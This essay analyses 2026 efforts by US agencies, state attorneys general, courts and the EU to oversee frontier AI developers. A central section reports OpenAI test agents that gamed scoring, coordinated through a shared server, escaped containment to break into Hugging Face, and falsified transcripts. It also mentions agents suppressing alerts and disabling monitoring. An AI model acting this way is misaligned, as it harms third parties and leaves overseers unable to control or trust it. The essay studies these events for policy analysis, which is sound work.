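Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review in roughly these steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
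2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting others, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government together select those partners.

One section of the order states that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the June letter a "stark contradiction" of that promise in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. But the wording says only that the order creates no licensing power. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those. Just Security points out that the president could not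 have created a mandatory licence without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

OpenAI was the next company to have a model ready. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after Fable 5 went offline. TechSpot reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, raised concerns. OpenAI agreed to begin with a small group of customers, a change Altman announced as "bad news". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government the customers' names and received feedback on them.

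OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", but that agreeing to it was the surest route to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI's tests had put Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, below the Critical level for cyberattack. The company's safety framework therefore did not block the launch, and the government asked for more caution than the framework required.

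The federal testing center examined the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and the public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days later than planned. But a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

That is legally correct. But if Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic had refused a request in June and then received a legally binding order. OpenAI's managers would have known this when they received a request of their own. The Center for American Progress concludes that the export controls worked as an implicit threat to every developer. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI agreed out of fear, but OpenAI has not said so.

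### Federal review since August

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by early August and explained it to selected companies at meetings on 4 August. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies outside the process could not find out what it required or which partners might receive models early. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview, and that a left-right coalition wanted the text made public. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

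In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a test of hacking ability might help attackers or let developers train their models for it. These risks do not justify hiding the procedure, the deadlines or the criteria for choosing partners.

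The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. A major developer may decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the dangers. The order also relies on money that agencies already have.

The testing center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Anthropic currently takes in that much revenue every two and a half hours. By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. It had also stopped publishing its findings, so the public cannot learn from it how the government assessed later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

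The administration has since relied more on companies' promises. In September Trump called for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and on 3 December officials and six companies set dates for some of the pact's measures, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Members of Congress have proposed a federal regulator with the legal power to block dangerous models, but none of their bills had become law by early December.

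### Speed without a standard

The June letter showed that outside gates can work in time, which had long been doubted. The shutdown came about three days after the release and only hours after the department sent the letter. An identifiable official signed the letter, and it worked despite management's objections.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating large developers, thinks the government lacked the knowledge to use this power well. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he writes that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved, including the administration, and that he knew of no one there with frontier AI experience. The center's director, Collin Burns, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but officials pushed him out in his first week. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House was worried about his ties to Anthropic. Ball adds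 that the remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Ball doesn't dispute that the dangers are real or that the government should address them. He expected officials without a standard to refuse every request for a general release, but both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale by 9 July, before the agencies had finished their framework. The center's specialists also tested both companies' models before the restrictions ended, so the government had some expertise to draw on. It is less clear whether Lutnick consulted them before he signed the letter.

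His criticism about the missing standard still holds. A developer can prepare for a test if it knows the standard, but otherwise it has to negotiate, which favors companies that can send engineers to Washington and have good relations with the administration. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was using existing powers to create a "backdoor licensing regime". Other critics point out that a company has little defense against a politically motivated decision if it can't cite published criteria or appeal. Anthropic had grounds to worry about this, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter while his department was fighting the company in court. But the administration also restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

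Delays also cost developers money. Ball notes that a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If they catch up four months after a model is ready, the 19-day shutdown would have used up about 16 per cent of Fable 5's best selling period, and the 13-day delay about 11 per cent of GPT-5.6's. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such restrictions could help Chinese developers, whose models American officials cannot withdraw. Ball also worries about safety, because companies improve safeguards by watching large numbers of people use their models. He thinks it dangerous for only a few powerful organizations to have the best models.

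The small model at the start covered dangerous steps that get past both the firm and outsiders, but not safe steps that outsiders stop by mistake. An official who banned everything would score perfectly on stopping dangers, with *c* equal to 1, and would be a terrible regulator. To judge the June letter fairly, we would need to know how much harm Fable 5 might have done in those 19 days, and the two sides never agreed on that. Anthropic claimed that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop all new releases. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a written standard would have let others check the claim.

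Rosenbacke and colleagues say that anyone with the power to stop AI must be accountable for using it. The department faced little accountability. It published no findings, had no independent review before acting and ended the ban before the legal questions were settled. Anthropic itself proposed a power to block unsafe models under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would probably take longer than 90 minutes, though a law could allow an emergency order that lapses unless officials justify it within a few days.

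### The Pentagon as a customer

Another part of the government had been using a different kind of power against Anthropic since February. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defense work. Hegseth and Trump also gave the government six months to stop using Anthropic's tools.

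Anthropic fought the designation in court. In May, two lawsuits were still open, and Tom's Hardware reported that a federal judge had called the Pentagon's move "Orwellian". The litigation was continuing in late June, when HSF Kramer expected decisions in late summer or autumn. Rozenshtein considers the designation legally dubious and thinks the export letter had a better legal basis.

An ordinary customer can refuse to buy a product or ask for different terms, but it cannot stop others from buying. Its influence depends on how much the supplier needs its money, and a competitor may accept the terms the first supplier refused. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. A regulator can bar sales even to people who want the product, so the company cannot escape by finding other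 customers. The Commerce Department cut off everyone else's access to Fable 5 in an evening, while the government needed months to remove Claude from its own offices.

The supply-chain label falls between the two. It uses the government's position as a buyer but also pressures defense contractors to avoid the company. Contract terms the administration proposed this year would go further in another way, by letting the government use any AI tool it buys as it sees fit. If every large laboratory wants federal business, the government is a big enough buyer to set terms for much of the industry without passing a law.

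The Pentagon was also pushing for fewer restrictions, while Commerce wanted stronger ones. Anthropic's ability to refuse protected a safeguard in the Pentagon dispute and, according to Sacks, kept a model with a weakness on the market in the Commerce dispute. Whether it is good for an outsider to prevail over a developer depends on what the outsider wants, as it did when Microsoft and OpenAI's staff brought Altman back in 2023.

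### Training and internal use

The government's measures differ in how early they can affect a model.

| Measure | What it applies to | If the company refuses | Earliest stage affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of 12 June | Two named Anthropic models | Criminal or civil penalties | Internal use by foreign staff |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | One family of OpenAI models | No stated penalty | Public launch |
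| Review under the executive order | Models that the NSA finds capable enough | No stated penalty | Development, if the developer asks for a review |
| Supply-chain designation | Anthropic as a supplier | Loss of defense business | Use by the military and its contractors |

The June letter reached further into the company than any other measure because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. But it divided staff by nationality, which has little to do with the danger. An American engineer could have gone on using Mythos 5 to write code or train its successor, while a foreign safety researcher could not have used it to study the reported jailbreak. Rozenshtein warned that such controls might shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter removed the restriction on foreign employees for Mythos 5.

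Mayer Brown thinks the letter, read broadly, could require licences for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI systems. Since laboratories employ many foreign researchers, the department might be able to slow a training run this way. It is unclear whether the department could order a run to stop, because a training run by American staff on American servers is not an export in any ordinary sense. Officials would also need to know that the model existed before they could name it in a letter.

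The executive order lets a developer consult the government about a model still in development, but the developer decides when. If the order had been in force for Mythos Preview, the government would have received the model on 8 March at the earliest, the full 30 days before its announcement on 7 April. By then the model would have been in internal use for 12 days, and training would have finished before that use began.

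A customer has even less influence over training. It can demand a specially trained version or refuse to buy until a supplier shows how it tests its models. In June Trump directed national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable, which gives them a reason to make such demands. But a contract covers what the buyer receives, so the developer can usually keep a more capable model for its own staff without telling the buyer.

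The review of GPT-5.6 had the same limit. In late June, while federal officials considered who could use the new models, OpenAI did not yet understand the stray traffic from its test agents. Those agents were running in the company's own tests, so the damage could begin without any customer receiving them.

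## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents and the lawsuits that followed

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got onto the internet without permission. In July, hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed their individual steps. Several states and campaign groups have since asked courts to make OpenAI change how it develops AI, and some want that development to stop.

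### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. To see the models' full abilities, it had switched off the safeguards it puts on its products and relied on closed-off computer environments to contain them. The test had 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents given these tasks rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat, found they could leave each other messages on a shared internal server, and used each other's discoveries to reach the internet.

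Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, sent three investigators at OpenAI's request. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could fake a pass on tasks they could not do. They often wrote in their reasoning that the break-in went beyond the task, but they took part anyway. They gained nothing from the attack. They expected the scoring program to check how they had reached an answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

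According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They then attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of part of it. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just put on general sale, carried out some of it.

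### Eight weeks of warnings

The table shows when people learned of the problem, based on OpenAI's two accounts.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet and left each other messages | One internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the server as a message board; they let the test continue | On-call security staff |
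| 5 July | Staff found that agents had seized control of the server, and took it offline | Security staff and the leaders handling the outage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as its reports show |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The public, though not OpenAI's part in it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the cause, and it told Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
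| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement | The public |

OpenAI's staff had two more chances to understand the problem between the first sighting in May and the discovery in July. They identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders dealing with the outage eight days later did not know the board existed, according to OpenAI. Repairing the server happened to wipe the board, and the agents built another within days.

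Calling the firm the best-informed decision-maker treats it as a single person. At OpenAI, a research team and some on-call staff had the information, but it did not reach anyone who both understood it and had the authority to act. The company has conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face also announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's own alert, so it recognized the attack before OpenAI did.

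### What outsiders learned, and from whom

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any other important removal. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their remit also excluded the company's investigation of the incident. They therefore explain the agents' behaviour in great detail, but not why staff let a test continue on 27 June.

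OpenAI's report does not explain that either. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls it "not the full report we need" and complains that it contains none of OpenAI's employees' reasoning and almost none of the models' own words. Even the transcripts are imperfect evidence. Agents had falsified the record of some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The falsified parts were small and meant to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader, but investigators rely on the same records.

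OpenAI later dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the abrupt dismissal of all three has made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They deny having leaked to the press. They are interested parties, but their complaint matters even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them, because an investigator who spends six days in a company depends on employees who are willing to talk.

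The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published the brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) on 21 September, drawing on the two companies' disclosures and METR's work. The panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected, but it is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, though it warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can stop more capable ones.

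OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another organization's test environment and broken into the live systems of real organizations. That is about one transcript in 35,000, too few for anyone to have found by reading a sample, and Anthropic had held the evidence without knowing it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly concludes in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern.

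### Evidence for both sides

Someone who ranks control over the firm first can point out that only OpenAI could have stopped the tests in time to prevent the break-in, because no regulator, auditor or court knew about the agents. In the small model of the ranking problem, the share of the firm's failures that outsiders can see (*d*) was close to zero until the harm was done.

Critics can answer that OpenAI had the best information and about six weeks to act on it before the attack, but did not stop the agents. Its staff saw agents on the internet in May, traced the message board in June and found a seized server on 5 July. The company restarted the tests two days later.

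A different board might not have helped. No public account suggests that the directors knew of the problem before 19 July. OpenAI brought in its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, to oversee the review afterwards (OpenAI, 2026). More cautious directors would have made a difference only if they had already given staff a firm rule, such as one that stops a test after any unauthorised internet access until a senior person restarts it. Legislators could impose the same rule without changing who sits on the board.

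The case for focusing on the firm depends largely on why the staff carried on. If they felt pressure to keep the tests on schedule, OpenAI's leaders created that pressure, and control over the firm becomes more important. If they misread something nobody had seen before, clearer rules and reporting lines would help more. OpenAI's own account, which may be self-serving, fits the second explanation better.

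A legal duty to report could have brought outsiders in earlier if it had not depended on OpenAI's view of what was serious. If a law had required developers to report any unauthorised internet access by a test agent within 15 days, the deadline California sets for critical safety incidents, the state would have received a report by 10 June, a month before the break-in. Officials might have understood the report no better than OpenAI's engineers did, but somebody senior at the company would probably have had to sign it and so would have learned about the message board.

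Such a duty would also produce many reports. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. A small state office could not study them all, so it would need a way to pick out the few that matter.

### The states' cases over the attack

In August, 15 states joined in a letter demanding more transparency from OpenAI, according to City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026). They argued that the company had failed to test its technology responsibly. The summary in the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* refers to a model that OpenAI had "released", but an internal model was mainly responsible. The mistake is understandable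 because most AI rules and most public attention begin at release. The letter could not compel an answer, and OpenAI chose what to include in the technical report it published later that month.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, around 1 October. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. By then there were several other requests for court orders. The table is based on IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

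| Who asked, and when | Defendants | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 28 September | OpenAI and Sam Altman | No new models without independent safeguards and approval; no ChatGPT for minors in Florida |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, 29 September | OpenAI | No access by its agents to others' systems without permission; safer development practices |
| Eight states, October | OpenAI | Financial penalties; no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values |
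| Public Citizen and three other groups, 12 November | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division | No further development of the most advanced models |
| California, 16 November | OpenAI's nonprofit and its corporation | Changed practices, surrender of profits, and civil penalties |

Bonta relies on two laws that apply to any business rather than on the memorandum he signed with OpenAI in 2025. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He says OpenAI broke it by misleading people about how safely it develops models and by letting agents enter other people's systems. His other claim is under public nuisance law, which forbids activities that harm a whole community or a considerable number of people. He argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

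Neither claim requires a model to be on sale or to exceed 10^26 operations. A court could therefore examine training and internal tests, the stages that the state AI laws and the federal review barely cover. The disadvantage is that OpenAI could not have looked up in advance how much containment the law required, because a judge would decide that afterwards, under words as broad as "unfair".

Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could instead count every misleading statement to a customer. In a New Mexico case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations and set a penalty of $375 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling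 to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Making OpenAI surrender profits may not add much, because it is hard to say what the company earned from a failed test. The order to change its practices is the part that could reduce future risk.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also quotes him listing steps OpenAI has taken since July, including publishing detailed reports and strengthening safeguards. Anthropic's four incidents support his first point, but they are a poor legal defence because a company does not escape liability by showing that its competitors did the same. No court had ruled on any of the claims when IBTimes UK reported on the complaint.

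### Florida's request for outside approval

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, had sued OpenAI and Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT's users. His claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. In September he filed the motion that would place OpenAI's next model under independent third-party oversight while the case is pending.

Uthmeier's evidence comes largely from OpenAI's own people. Altman had told the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" unless it could make an extremely strong case that they would stay under human control. Paul Christiano, who had just joined the nonprofit's board, saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term and did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce it enough. According to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*,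 Uthmeier wrote that the defendants had publicly endorsed such an order and asked the government "to tie them to the mast". An Anthropic board member had used the same image in February to explain why Anthropic would no longer bind itself.

Pusateri answered that OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI had announced the pause three days before the motion, after another agent got out of its training environment and reached a public chatbot. This happened a month after OpenAI published its plan to contain its agents better. Pusateri also said that OpenAI wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

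Under its own pause, OpenAI decides when to restart training, using safeguards that it judges sufficient, whereas Florida's order would require somebody else to agree. Altman has said he wants governments to set such limits, but when Uthmeier invited him to join the motion, OpenAI did not.

A Florida judge may not be able to grant the injunction Uthmeier wants, because the statute he cites allows a statewide injunction, as Tom's Hardware points out, and OpenAI is based in California. The case has also moved slowly. OpenAI had it transferred to federal court on 2 July, and a federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The dispute over which court should hear the case lasted longer than the time between the first odd traffic in May and OpenAI's discovery of the attack. The motion was still pending on 12 November.

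### Campaign groups and the five largest developers

Private groups have sued under the same California laws as Bonta. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, was the first to sue over the attack, ten weeks after OpenAI announced its involvement. A private plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant harmed it specifically. The group says it had to divert staff and money from its usual work to explain the incident to regulators and the public. A court may find that this harm isn't enough. Pusateri called the suit "completely without merit".

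Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI went much further, arguing that developing products that could kill everyone is an unfair business practice and a public nuisance. Like Uthmeier, they quote the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. They also cite cases in which models escaped from tests and attacked government websites. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes that the suit does not require any company to withdraw an existing product while the case goes on.

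The claim is ambitious, and a judge would probably hesitate to halt an industry because of harm that has not happened. But it addresses a problem with the cases against OpenAI alone, which is that an order against one company would let its competitors race ahead, as in the game between firms A and B. This is the sensible part of Pusateri's objection. An order against all five would slow them all without giving any of them an advantage over the others. Developers in China and any American company that the groups did not name would still be free to continue.

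### Suits over harm to ChatGPT's users

Most of the litigation against OpenAI concerns ordinary use of its chatbot. The eight states that sued in October say ChatGPT has hurt children, given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, the Associated Press reported. British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

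Survivors and relatives of the victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI argues that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a "product" that can be defective (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One widow has replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too.

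These cases may settle questions that matter for more dangerous systems. If a model is a product, people it injures can sue over a defective design without proving that the developer was careless. The defence that blames criminals would be much weaker in a case like Hugging Face's, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and no human criminal was involved.

### What courts can find out

Courts can force a company to disclose information it would not publish. In discovery, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, and state attorneys general can demand much the same during an investigation. The public first heard about one attack on Hugging Face, then learned of more than 80 losses of control after Bonta's office had questioned OpenAI. The office says the true extent is still unknown because OpenAI has not answered all its "detailed questions", according to the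 Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

Evidence from one case can also be used in later ones. Florida relies heavily on Greg Brockman's diary and the testimony of Tasha McCauley, a former director, both of which came out at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Although Musk lost, his lawsuit raised *d* for later plaintiffs.

Litigation may also discourage companies from volunteering information. In September OpenAI published six reports on misbehaviour by its models, and within weeks Uthmeier used the company's security disclosures against it in a motion. Bonta's complaint cites an October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Lawyers might therefore advise other laboratories to write less down. The obvious remedy is to make disclosure compulsory, so that candid companies are no worse off than secretive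 ones.

### Why damages may fail for a catastrophe

Damages are meant to compensate victims and to give companies a reason to be careful, since a firm that expects to pay for accidents will spend money on preventing them. The second purpose is the one that matters for safety, and it depends on the firm being able to pay.

If a firm worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm with its next model, the expected loss is $100 billion. But the firm cannot pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, a tenth of the total. The public bears the rest. A $30 billion safeguard that removed the danger would therefore be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the firm's shareholders more than it saved them.

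More generally, when a harm *H* exceeds the firm's assets *A*, the firm bears a fraction *A*/*H* of it. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The firm's true share is probably smaller than a tenth, for reasons that the table introduces one at a time.

| Assumption | Firm's expected payment | Share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The firm pays out everything it was worth | $10 billion | 10% |
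| The disaster has cut its value to $200 billion | $2 billion | 2% |
| The victims also have only an even chance of winning | $1 billion | 1% |

The second row is realistic because a developer's value is mostly expected future profits, and few people would buy from a company that had just caused a catastrophe. Victims would also have to share what was left with other creditors, such as cloud suppliers. The law can make a firm buy insurance, but an insurer's assets are limited too. In the worst case, there would be no court and nobody to compensate.

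Damages are also paid only after the harm is done, so liability prevents harm only if the prospect of paying changes behaviour beforehand. It does so for road accidents, where drivers and insurers have long experience of the odds, but nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes. Liability will not deter a chief executive who puts the risk at one in a million, even if the true figure is one in a hundred.

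This problem doesn't arise with smaller accidents, because a firm worth $1 trillion could pay in full for many attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Better containment would help prevent both small and large accidents, so strict liability for the small ones would make the large ones somewhat less likely. Liability is therefore a useful safeguard against frequent minor failures but a weak one against a company whose first serious failure is enormous.

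### Acting before the harm

Defenders of the courts reply that courts can act before a catastrophe, for example by awarding punitive damages on top of ordinary damages to punish and deter. Suppose the carelessness that creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe also creates a 50 per cent chance of a minor accident. If the court charged the firm an extra $180 billion for the minor accident, the firm's expected payments would rise by $90 billion. That equals the part of the expected loss that the firm would otherwise escape, and a firm worth $1 trillion could afford the $180 billion.

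The US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory damages will seldom be constitutional. If an accident cost its victims $100 million, punitive damages would usually be limited to a little under $1 billion, far less than $180 billion. A legislature might have more freedom to set heavy penalties for near misses, but someone would still have to estimate how close each one had come to disaster.

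An injunction avoids the problem of assets because it requires the firm to change what it does, not just pay for it. A court can also order a defendant to pay for cleaning up a public nuisance. In the New Mexico case, a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million for cleanup on top of the jury's penalty. If Bonta wins, a judge could in principle set conditions on OpenAI's tests before another escape and punish the company for contempt if it disobeys.

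Uthmeier's difficulty is persuading a judge in time. He has to show that he is likely to win the underlying case, and the harm he most wants to prevent has never occurred. The public warnings from OpenAI's leaders help him, but they are too general for a judge to work out which training run to stop. If he succeeds, the judge will also have to choose or approve the independent third party and give it a standard to apply, with no more technical expertise than the Commerce Department had in June. Commerce took Fable 5 offline within hours, whereas Florida's motion had been pending for more than six weeks by 12 November, about as long as OpenAI had between the first sighting of its agents on the internet and their attack on Hugging Face.

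A ban on training would also be hard to enforce, because Bonta or Uthmeier could ask a judge to punish a breach only after an employee, an inspector or OpenAI itself told them about it.

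## Standing regulators in Europe and in bills before the US Congress

A regulator with permanent staff and a right to inspect can look for breaches without waiting for someone to report them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives this role for the most capable models to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The United States has no such regulator, but by early December 2026 members of Congress had made three serious proposals for one.

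### The Commission's powers

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. A developer that puts such a model on the EU market (a "provider") must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to the companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Wang notes that these duties began on 2 August 2025.

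Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, including by attacking them, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The law presumes systemic risk when a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users, so an unusually efficient developer may still be covered.

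Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework and to send the Commission a report on each model before releasing it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code that summer. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

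If the Commission suspects a problem, it can go through these steps:

1. It asks the provider for documents and information.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It requires the provider to comply with the Act or, if the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern, to reduce the risk.
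4. It requires the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
5. It fines a provider that breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores a required measure. The limit is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

For a company with Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion, a fine of 3 per cent would be about $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum California can impose for a violation.

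The Act set these powers to start on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, and gave models already on sale in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit, but did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models. An inquiry opened on the first day would have been only four months old in early December 2026. A fine or a recall by then was unlikely, because the company has a right to respond.

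The Act is weakest before a model reaches the market, because it excludes research, testing and development done before then. The code asks signatories to consider risks throughout a model's life, but the rules at best marginally cover a model that its developer never intends to sell, such as the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor how the systems work, keep their logs and assign people to oversee them. Wang points out that deployers remain free to organize this oversight with their own staff and resources. A bank can therefore stop a loan decision that the developer never hears about, but the bank learns nothing about how the developer trained the model.

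### The FRONTIER Act

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three American proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Under its original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), duties grow with the size of the developer:

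- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the regulator about critical safety incidents.
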